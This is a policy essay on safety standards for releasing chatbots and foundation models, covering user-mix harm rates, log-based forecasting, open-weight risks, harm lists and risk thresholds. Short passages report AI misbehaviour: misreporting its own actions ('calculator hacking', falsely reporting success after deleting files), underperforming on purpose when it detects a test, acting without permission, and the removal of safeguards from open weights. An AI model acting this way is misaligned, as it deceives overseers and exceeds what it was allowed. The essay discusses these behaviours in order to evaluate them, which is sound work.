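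The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that engineers evaluate the risk of each known hazardous scenario and change the system until that risk is acceptable. They can't do this for scenarios they haven't thought of, so they have to show by statistical testing that the total risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence". One way to find these scenarios is to vary the features of a scenario, systematically or at random. Once engineers find a hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one and they can work on it.

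To measure the risk, the engineers need to know how often each scenario happens and how bad the result would be, as well as how many scenarios there are. A thousand strange situations that almost never occur may matter less than one mistake at ordinary junctions.

Car engineers haven't found a way to list every hazard in advance either. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are. Chatbot developers have a further handicap because they can't observe how the public uses a model before releasing it, whereas a carmaker can send a test fleet onto public roads, where it meets ordinary traffic in roughly natural proportions.

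The car standard's definition of misuse also needs changing. It covers drivers who switch on a motorway function in a city or fall asleep when the system needs supervision, but it leaves out anyone who intends to cause harm. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard. A committee that copied this definition would drop the scammers from the deployment population. For a foundation model, foreseeable misuse has to mean use that the developer did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour or known attackers.

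The duty to keep monitoring after release transfers much better. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to define a monitoring process before release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking the accuracy of the original risk estimate as one of that process's tasks. An AI developer could do the same by publishing its expected mix of users and comparing it with the actual mix some months later.

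### How the mix of users changes the result

The harm rate is the share of uses, conversations or users in which a defined harm occurs. The unit matters because people who use a chatbot heavily count for more in a share of conversations than in a share of users. If $w_g$ is the share of conversations that belong to segment $g$, and $r_g$ is the harm rate in that segment, the overall harm rate is

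$$R = \sum_g w_g \, r_g$$

The shares must add up to 100%, so each conversation has to be counted in exactly one segment. But a conversation may fit several, as when a frightened teenager writes in Kazakh about a medicine. One workable rule is to count it in the segment with the highest harm rate.

In this made-up example, a developer has tested a chatbot on four segments. The columns on the right show the worst possible mix if each segment's real share can be up to three times its share in the test.

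| Segment | Test share | Harm rate | Adds to R | Worst-case share | Adds to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Advice on health, money or law | 20% | 0.02% | 0.004% | 60% | 0.012% |
| Poorly tested languages | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% | 24% | 0.024% |
| People in crisis | 2% | 1% | 0.020% | 6% | 0.060% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.039% | 100% | 0.097% |

The worst mix gives the segment with the highest rate of harm its maximum share of 6%, the next highest its maximum of 24%, and so on until the shares add up to 100%. This raises the overall rate from 0.039% to 0.097%, or from 390 harmful conversations in a million to 970. If the developer knows nothing about the shares, it can't rule out that everyone is in crisis, so the worst case is 1%, or 10,000 in a million.

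Suppose the standard sets the limit at 0.05%. The model passes if the public matches the test and fails under either of the other assumptions, even though its behaviour within each segment does not change.

The pass is also fragile. People in crisis account for 2% of the conversations but just over half of the harm. If their real share were 3.2%, and routine use were lower by the same amount, the model would fail. It would also fail if the shares of all three riskier segments grew by a factor of 1.4. The non-work share of ChatGPT use grew by almost that much in one year, from 53% to 73%.

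The factor of three is a judgement, and a cautious panel might prefer ten. But a standard could at least require each developer to publish the factor at which its model would stop passing. Readers could then see that this model has almost no margin, whatever they thought of the limit.

None of these calculations covers a segment that nobody listed. Even the 1% figure assumes that no unlisted segment has a higher harm rate than the worst of the four measured. Suppose testers overlooked people who ask the chatbot how to combine street drugs, and that this segment makes up 0.5% of conversations and has a harm rate of 5%. The overall rate would then be about 0.064%, and the model would fail even if the developer had the proportions of the other four segments exactly right.

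The developer can also run the calculation in reverse to find how much harm from unlisted segments would bring the model to the limit. The harm rate of 0.039% is 0.011 percentage points below the limit. An unlisted segment with 1% of all conversations would use up that gap at a harm rate of about 1.1%, which is barely worse than the rate for people in crisis. This calculation does not establish whether such a segment exists.

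### Learning about the public from usage logs

What the public does now is usually the best evidence of what it will do later. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way of using this evidence at OpenAI, with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off old conversations after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and had another model grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release.

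Unlike a list of segments, a random sample of real conversations contains the existing users in roughly their true proportions, including groups that nobody has named, so the developer can estimate $R$ without guessing any $w_g$. The average can still obscure bad results for an unnamed group, so somebody has to read the bad replies and ask who received them.

The forecasts were informative but far from exact. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better on most of the misbehaviours whose rates really changed, which are the ones a release panel would worry about.

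The forecast was furthest off for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their replay software and the real product. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period to separate that problem from changes in the public. The largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the software had matched the product perfectly.

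That number helps in choosing how far to let the shares vary. In the example above, allowing each share to triple also multiplied the overall rate by about 2.5. So a factor of three doesn't seem unreasonably cautious, even for a routine update to a chatbot with a stable public.

The logs have gaps that are probably not random. The study includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, use through OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file. People with embarrassing or dangerous questions have an obvious reason to choose temporary chats, so the harm rate could well be higher in the excluded traffic, which nobody can replay.

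Old logs also record only what people asked the old model, so if a new model can manage a bank account, its predecessor's logs won't include requests to do so. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do. Rates of misbehaviour also change without a new release. For a typical category, they varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

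A company launching its first chatbot has no logs, and neither does an outside evaluator. The team tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, but surprisingly good for volunteers' conversations that were two or three years out of date. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models because its conversations came from users of OpenAI's.

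### Other ways to fill the gap

Foreseeable-use analysis needs no data. A team whose members have different backgrounds lists who might use the model, for what, and how it could go wrong, perhaps with Khlaaf's headings as a prompt. The team can think of uses that no log contains, such as those a new tool will make possible. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a set of questions from the first Singapore Conference on AI, includes the question of how to design a report that states the expected users, the intended outcomes and the harms the developer anticipates. A reporting rule like that would be easy to agree on. But the analysis only names segments, without giving their shares, and it leaves out any use the team doesn't think of. For example, a team of engineers in one city will probably miss much of what people in Tashkent do with a chatbot.

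A standard can also set a separate safety floor for each vulnerable segment, so that the model must meet a harm limit among minors or people in crisis regardless of its average. In the example, the overall rate is 0.039%, but the rate among people in crisis is 1%, which a floor would reveal. If every segment meets the limit of 0.05%, the whole population does too, whatever each segment's share of users, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the segment rates. Only two of the four segments in the example meet that limit.

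The weakness of floors is that they depend on who defines the segments. If the developer merged the people in crisis with the routine users, the combined segment would have a harm rate of 0.0375% and would pass. The standard itself therefore has to define the vulnerable segments. SCAI's participants wanted the costs and benefits of AI broken down by sub-population, which would make this kind of merging easier to spot. Each extra segment also needs its own test, with a sample large enough to detect rare harms and sometimes with human participants who may be hard to recruit ethically. And a floor for minors protects a 15-year-old only if the product can identify her as a minor or treats every user as a possible minor.

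François and colleagues report on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, and count the scarcity of multilingual benchmarks among the significant gaps in safety work. The easiest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. This can reveal that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Burmese. It will miss harms that have no English counterpart, such as those involving local slang for a drug or a rumour about one ethnic group. Graders who don't read the language well may miss them too. Some languages will always remain untested, so the standard needs a rule for them, which might be to assume the worst rate measured in any tested language.

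The last option is to change the population instead of describing it. A developer that admits only vetted security staff can list its users, ask them what they do with the model, and remove anyone who abuses it. This largely eliminates the unknown shares, but it also excludes the public, and the developer can learn little from professionals about how a lonely teenager will use the same model. People outside the group can still be harmed, for example if someone takes over a vetted user's account and uses the model to attack them. Limited access makes most sense as one stage of a gradual release, during which the developer learns about the people it will admit next.

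### Open-weight models

An open-weight release makes almost everything in this section harder. Copies of the model run on other people's computers, so the developer gets no logs from them and can't restrict who uses them. Anyone can fine-tune the weights, merge them with another model's or strip out the safeguards, and then pass the result on, so the developer also doesn't know which version people are using.

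Partnership on AI has expanded its deployment guidance to cover the organisations between the developer and the user, which can include a hosting site, a company that adapts the model, an app developer and an app store. One of its examples is Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned for medicine. Medical staff and patients ask it different questions than Llama's ordinary users ask Llama, so the share of each kind of question changes. Fine-tuning may also change how the model answers, so the harm rates Meta measured may no longer apply.

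With a closed product, the developer can at least measure $r_g$ for the segments it has listed. For an open-weight model, each altered version has its own harm rates. Suppose the original model has the example's overall harm rate of 0.039%, and altered copies handle 5% of all conversations with a harm rate of 2%. The combined rate is then 0.137%, and nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from versions the developer never tested.

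Partnership on AI's guidance reports a suggestion that developers hold open models to a stricter standard than closed ones, because they can do less about problems after an open model is released. It also says that tests can include fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible. Such tests are sensible, though the guidance acknowledges that they may miss some kinds of misuse.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers tell the people who download their models. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main model-hosting site, in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, the document that describes a model on the site, and 85% stated a licence. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids. Popular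 models were no better documented than less popular ones.

They also counted 75.2% of the models as having safety-specific information, but the real state of safety documentation is probably worse than this figure suggests. The team searched the cards for keywords, and its lists for both weapons risks and information security include the word "capabilities". A card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would have counted under both headings.

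Their position paper proposes three changes meant to work together. Developers would add a safety card, adopt a standard form of acceptable use policy, and replace general open-source licences with ones written for models, so that the use policy becomes part of the licence. Of the 500 models, 61.4% use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force.

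The safety card is the part most relevant to the unknown public. In it, the developer lists the other models that shaped this one, including models that only generated its training data or judged its answers. The developer also describes how it trained the model to be safe and how the model responds to harmful requests, including indirect ones and ones that escalate over several turns. Another entry covers how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer can tick boxes for what it hasn't evaluated, such as safety across languages. According to the card, its safety claims apply "only to this specific release", so whoever modifies the model and passes it on must evaluate it again.

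Chae and colleagues assert that safety properties don't automatically carry over to altered versions of a model, but they don't measure how often those properties are lost. The claim is plausible, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has given a similar warning about fine-tuning. A standard would still need measurements showing whether safeguards usually survive a small company's well-meant changes.

The card would help a careful company that wants to build on someone else's model. It relies on developers to report honestly on themselves, and it makes numerical test results optional, so a panel couldn't work out a harm rate from it. It has no effect on a person who downloads a model, removes the safeguards and tells nobody. For such people, the developer can only test what the model can do without safeguards, and a standard for open-weight release will have to give that result much more weight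 than any estimate of average harm.

François and colleagues argue that openness can also improve safety, because outsiders can examine a model and adapt its safeguards to their own language and culture. Uzbek speakers with access to the weights may well find problems that the developer's team would have missed. But they will mostly find them after the release, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

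## Choosing the harms the standard must cover

A standard has to name the harms it covers before anyone can test a model against it. A harm rate measures only one defined harm, so a developer that knows exactly who its users are may still miss a harm that nobody told it to count. For example, a chatbot could refuse every request for help with a cyberattack and still encourage a lonely user to stop seeing friends.

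### Four kinds of harm and the evidence for each

Misuse means that a model helps someone who intends harm, such as a person trying to make a toxin or break into a hospital's network. Testers have to find out whether the model can help with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to get past them. They also have to measure the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to what that person could already do with a search engine and existing models. Unskilled testers will underestimate the risk, so the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has developers match likely attackers' skill at drawing out what a model can do. Usage logs help less, because a competent attacker may account for only a handful of conversations among hundreds of millions.

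Ordinary use can also harm the user, for example through a wrong drug dose, encouragement to self-harm, or emotional dependence. A grader can judge a wrong dose from a single reply. Dependence builds over weeks, so researchers would have to follow real users and compare them with similar people who don't use the product. They can collect much of that evidence only after release. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of the Code that their risk assessments can draw on analysis of actual use, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

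A model can also take unauthorised or deceptive action itself, such as deleting files it was told to leave alone and then reporting success. Testers check for this by giving the model tools in a simulated workplace and reading the steps it took, since its own report may be false. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, which can make the test results unreliable.

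The last category is unintended harm to people who never use the model. A patient's record may contain a treatment the model invented, and the people who label violent material for a developer may suffer from the work. Prompting the model reveals very little about either harm. Evaluators need hospital audits, the developer's records of energy use and labour, and complaints from people who may not know that AI was involved. Scam victims may never have used the model either, but assessing that harm requires evidence about misuse, so it makes sense to exclude it from this category.

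### What the existing lists leave out

The Code names four "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

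The list dates from July 2025 and still seems to hold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named the same four risks, along with threats to fundamental rights, when EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026. On 28 October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets another part of the safety chapter.

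CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, discrimination, and risks to privacy and the environment. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced models, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale. A wrong drug dose probably fails the first condition because much weaker models make the same mistake, so the Code could leave out a harm that thousands of people suffer.

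AILuminate, the MLCommons consortium's benchmark for consumer chatbots, covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. It mainly measures how readily a system gives hazardous replies to malicious or vulnerable users, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A reply fails on self-harm if it enables, encourages or endorses the act, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. A flat refusal to talk to a suicidal user would therefore pass. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges, MLCommons notes, so it can't detect dependence on the chatbot.

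The 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts uses a much broader list of 24 risks. The list comes from a taxonomy compiled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks.

| Kind of harm | EU Code's four named risks | AILuminate | The Delphi's 24 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation | Weapons and many crimes | Weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation |
| Ordinary use | Mostly missing | Self-harm, bad specialist advice | False information, toxic content, overreliance |
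| The model's own actions | Loss of control | Missing | Misalignment, dangerous capabilities |
| People who never use it | Mainly as victims of attacks | Defamation, privacy | Inequality, environmental harm, concentration of power |

Merging the EU's four risks with AILuminate's hazards would still leave out dependence. It's also debatable whether "loss of control" includes a model starting a project without asking permission, one of the failings OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. The Delphi study's list covers nearly everything, but it includes problems that no one can fix in a single model, such as competition between developers.

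### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's written reasons and the spread of ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

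To rate severity, an expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for the harm a risk would cause over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. The experts did this once for a world with no additional AI-specific precautions ("business as usual") and again for one where governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest mean severity:

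| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none fell below 5%.

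These averages are not a consensus. The study required near-uniform ratings only for questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. When rating severity, the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

They agreed much more about who would be vulnerable. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public subject to the decisions of a system they don't use, received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and most of those ratings met the strict rule. Developers of general-purpose models were rated only moderately to highly vulnerable, at 3 or 4. They received 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is probably the study's most useful result for a release standard, because it gives a good reason to cover harms to users and bystanders, who can do little to protect themselves.

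The probabilities are much harder to use. They would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 if they were treated as 18 independent risks of 10% each. The researchers warn against this reading because they never asked for a joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. The threshold also equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses, which values a life at $100,000, and an expert could give a risk a high score on financial losses alone. During piloting, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

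The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes far higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe, one causing 800 million deaths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

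Even the ranking is fragile, since the top five risks were practically tied, with mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The ranking also depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a website about the study, defines this risk as including emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI. A standards committee that covered only the top ten risks would include this one if it used the experts' greatest concerns, but not if it used severity.

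The experts estimated the effects of AI as a whole, but a release panel needs to know how much risk one model would add. An estimated 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks can justify testing every powerful model for related abilities, but the panel can't infer from it how much a particular model would raise that chance.

### What developers report and what outsiders can check

A committee could instead begin with the harms that people already evaluate. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. On each topic,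 a report scored 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but that comparison probably overstates the difference. The team scored each developer's report on all seven topics, whereas it found outside papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones. Outside papers were probably scored only on the topics they covered, because their average would be lower if a paper on bias had received a zero for ignoring carbon emissions. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, so a bad test described in detail can score well. But the developers' low scores are worrying even without the comparison.

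Outsiders covered bias, sensitive content and unequal performance fairly well. They can't do the same for energy use or labour, because only the developer has the records. About 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders rarely covered the subject either.

Some of these gaps have little to do with whether developers can measure the harm. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, so developers once reported these costs in some detail and then mostly stopped. Reporting on bias also declined, though its average score recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, when the sample included only 11 models.

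The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that notions of sensitive content are easier to "formulate and crystallize and measure" once the cultural background is fixed. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid so as not to look bad. A list of harms based on current practice would therefore reflect what is convenient for developers as well as what is feasible.

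### A rule for including a harm

A committee needs a rule that it can apply to any proposed harm, including one that nobody has measured yet. A reasonable rule has three conditions for getting onto the list:

1. **Severity.** The harm is serious for the person who suffers it, or serious in total because it reaches so many people.
2. **Plausibility.** It has already happened, or experts can write down a realistic path from the release to the harm.
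3. **Link to the model.** The developer's choices about this model and its safeguards would noticeably change how much of the harm occurs.

The developer's duties for each harm on the list then depend on whether a repeatable test exists. If one does, the developer runs it before release. If not, the developer states publicly that it hasn't measured the harm, monitors it after release, and helps pay for a test by a fixed date. Without that deadline, developers could use "not yet testable" as a permanent excuse.

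Suppose a committee scores six harms from 0 to 3. The scores are invented, but they show why testability should not count towards inclusion.

| Harm | Severity | Plausibility | Link | Testability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Acting without permission | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Rude replies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
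| Emotional dependence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Job losses in an occupation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If the committee includes every harm whose four scores add up to at least 9, the standard will cover rude replies but not emotional dependence. If it instead requires at least 2 points on each of the three conditions, the standard will cover emotional dependence and leave out rude replies, which met the first rule only because they are common and easy to count.

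Choosing harms by whether they can be tested is also circular. Evaluators have little reason to develop a test for a harm that no standard mentions, so the harm remains untestable and is left off the next list too. The recitals of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code instead invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data.

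The link condition has a drawback too, because it leaves out harms that are large only in total. If a hundred releases each contribute 1% of the job losses in an occupation, none of them has a noticeable effect. Carbon emissions raise the same problem. A release standard can require developers to disclose their energy use without setting a pass mark, but it is a poor tool for preventing unemployment. The Delphi study similarly leaves harms that arise from market structure to competition policy and labour protections.

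### A short list or a broad one

The best argument for limiting the standard to a short list of catastrophic risks is that some mistakes are irreversible. Nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once they have spread, whereas a developer can correct bad medical advice in next week's update, although that will be too late for some users. On this view, skilled evaluators should spend their scarce time on risks that developers could not correct after release.

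Evaluation time is scarce. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. At that rate, a single team working through four risks in turn would need 80 business days, and 24 risks would take 480, or nearly two years. Several teams could work in parallel if enough qualified ones existed. The risks on the short list also still need much more work. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk alone are hard to compare between developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

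A short list also leaves other harms to laws such as consumer protection and medical regulation, which can deal with many of them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

Supporters of a broad list can reply that the harms the public encounters are mostly ordinary ones, such as bad advice. Suppose a release adds a one in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the same product has 500 million users and its bad advice kills one in ten million of them each year, that causes 50 deaths a year. But if the added chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, more than the toll from bad advice. No existing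 test can distinguish between those two chances, so a committee can't justify leaving out ordinary harms on the grounds that they are smaller.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* also raised a legal objection. An earlier draft of the Code made developers "commit to treating" some risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" risks to fundamental rights, which the analysis found hard to reconcile with the place of fundamental rights in the AI Act. The final Code changed the wording but still separates four compulsory risks from others that the developer has to identify.

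One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us." If that is typical, the most practical argument for a broad list is that a harm missing from the standard will often go untested, whatever other laws apply.

The broad list seems better for release to the general public. The argument for a short list is largely about where to focus testing effort, and a standard can test some harms less intensively without dropping them from the list. It could reserve long outside evaluations for catastrophic risks and cover most ordinary harms with automated tests and usage data. The Code already has two such tiers, but it leaves much of the second up to each developer. Developers have a reason to leave out harms that would embarrass them, so a consensus standard should name those harms itself.

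The list of harms will also have to grow. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. But a new model could gain access to people's bank accounts between reviews, so it should be possible to add a harm that meets the three conditions without waiting for the next review.

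## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

A committee that has agreed on a list of harms still has to decide how much of each harm it will accept. A limit of zero would ban every chatbot that answers health questions, including those that help far more people than they hurt, because with enough users any of them will sometimes give someone a wrong dose.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, governments set out to define the point at which an advanced model's risks would be severe without safeguards. As of January 2026, nobody had published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). AI developers and other industries use several kinds of acceptance criteria, and a model that passes one can fail another.

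### Absolute limits

An absolute limit sets how often harm of a given severity may happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

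Outsiders can check a decision against a limit like this, and the limit does not change when competitors do worse. The strictest form is a red line, which does not use a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes growing support for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone would find unacceptable.

For AI, *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period, which can be written as

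$$R = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,h(\omega)$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome and $h(\omega)$ is the harm it does. A single limit on $R$ would treat some very different risks as equal. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people and the certainty of killing ten both come to ten expected deaths, but a government could cope with the second much more easily. Separate limits for separate levels of severity avoid this problem.

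The main weakness of an absolute limit is that somebody has to estimate $p$. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of flights, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. The probability also depends on how people deploy the model. A buffer between the worst plausible failure and the limit would partly address these problems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends considering one, especially for the most advanced models. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate could be off by a factor of three, the developer would need an estimate of 1 in 300,000 or lower.

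### The same rate among 1.2 billion people

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If a product with that many users seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each week, it harms 12,000 people a week. A weekly rate also makes the risk look small. If the weekly risk is constant, somebody who uses the product every week for a year would face about a 1 in 1,900 risk of serious harm.

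Limits from other industries don't transfer well to a product with this many users. Suppose the nuclear figure of 1 in a million a year is the risk of death for each person living near a plant. If 100,000 people live nearby, that is an average of one death every ten years. For 1.2 billion chatbot users, the same "broadly acceptable" risk would mean 1,200 deaths a year. The aviation limit would also allow more than one catastrophic failure a week if each user spent an hour a week with the chatbot.

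A committee could limit the risk per user or the total number of people harmed. Suppose it considers a limit of 2 in 100,000 users a week and a limit of 1,000 people a week. The models here are invented:

| Release | Weekly users | Harm rate per week | People harmed per week | Per-user limit | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, large company | 1.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | Pass | Fail |
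| Model A, start-up | 5 million | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Model B, start-up | 5 million | 10 in 100,000 | 500 | Fail | Pass |

The large company's release of Model A is safe enough per user but too harmful in total. Model B poses ten times the risk to each user, which is too high, but its total harm is acceptable.

A strict cap on the total could easily increase harm. To meet it, the large company would have to turn away all but 100 million of its users. If the other 1.1 billion moved to products as risky as Model B, those products would harm 110,000 people a week, and the company's remaining users would add another 1,000. The total would be over nine times what it was before the cap. Some of the people turned away would stop using chatbots instead of switching, but the cap would reduce total harm only if more than 90% of the 1.1 billion did so. A company could also get around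 the cap by splitting its product into twelve brands.

A per-user limit misses harm to people who aren't users. One criminal among 1.2 billion users could defraud thousands of people or shut down a hospital, and the share of users harmed would still be zero. The committee therefore needs to measure misuse by the number of victims.

For ordinary harms, a standard could use both limits. Meeting the per-user limit, along with separate floors for vulnerable groups, could be a condition of release. If the total harm exceeded its limit, the developer would have to look harder for ways to reduce it but could keep the product on the market.

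### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers already have a rule for that second duty, the ALARP principle, which requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". UK regulators apply it to nuclear risks that fall between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels. The operator must keep adding protections until the next one would cost far too much for the safety it adds.

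ALARP accounts for scale without a cap. Suppose an extra filter costs $50 million a year and halves the harm from Model A. At the large company, it would spare 6,000 people a week, or 312,000 a year, at a cost of about $160 each. At the start-up, it would spare 1,300 people a year at a cost of about $38,500 each. A committee could reasonably require the filter from the large company and not from the start-up, even though they released the same model.

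If a filter also blocks harmless questions about medicines, people lose help they needed. The developer should count that loss as well as the money the filter costs.

Requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) depends on cost figures that the developer knows best and has a reason to exaggerate. ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk. The developer of an open-weight model can do very little about altered copies, so the risk from those copies could be as low as reasonably practicable and still be intolerable. The nuclear industry deals with this by pairing ALARP with an absolute limit, and an AI standard would have to do the same.

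### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A marginal-risk criterion limits only the risk a release adds to what people already face. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with the risk in a world where nobody uses language models. The researchers break an attack into steps and estimate each step from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews every scenario. They then estimate how much risk language models add. The method works differently for loss of control, which has no earlier risk to compare with.

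The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds is that withholding it protects nobody if people can already get the same help elsewhere. People make this argument most often about open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it merely matches tools that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't compare models with such tools systematically. A comparison made at release also can't establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards.

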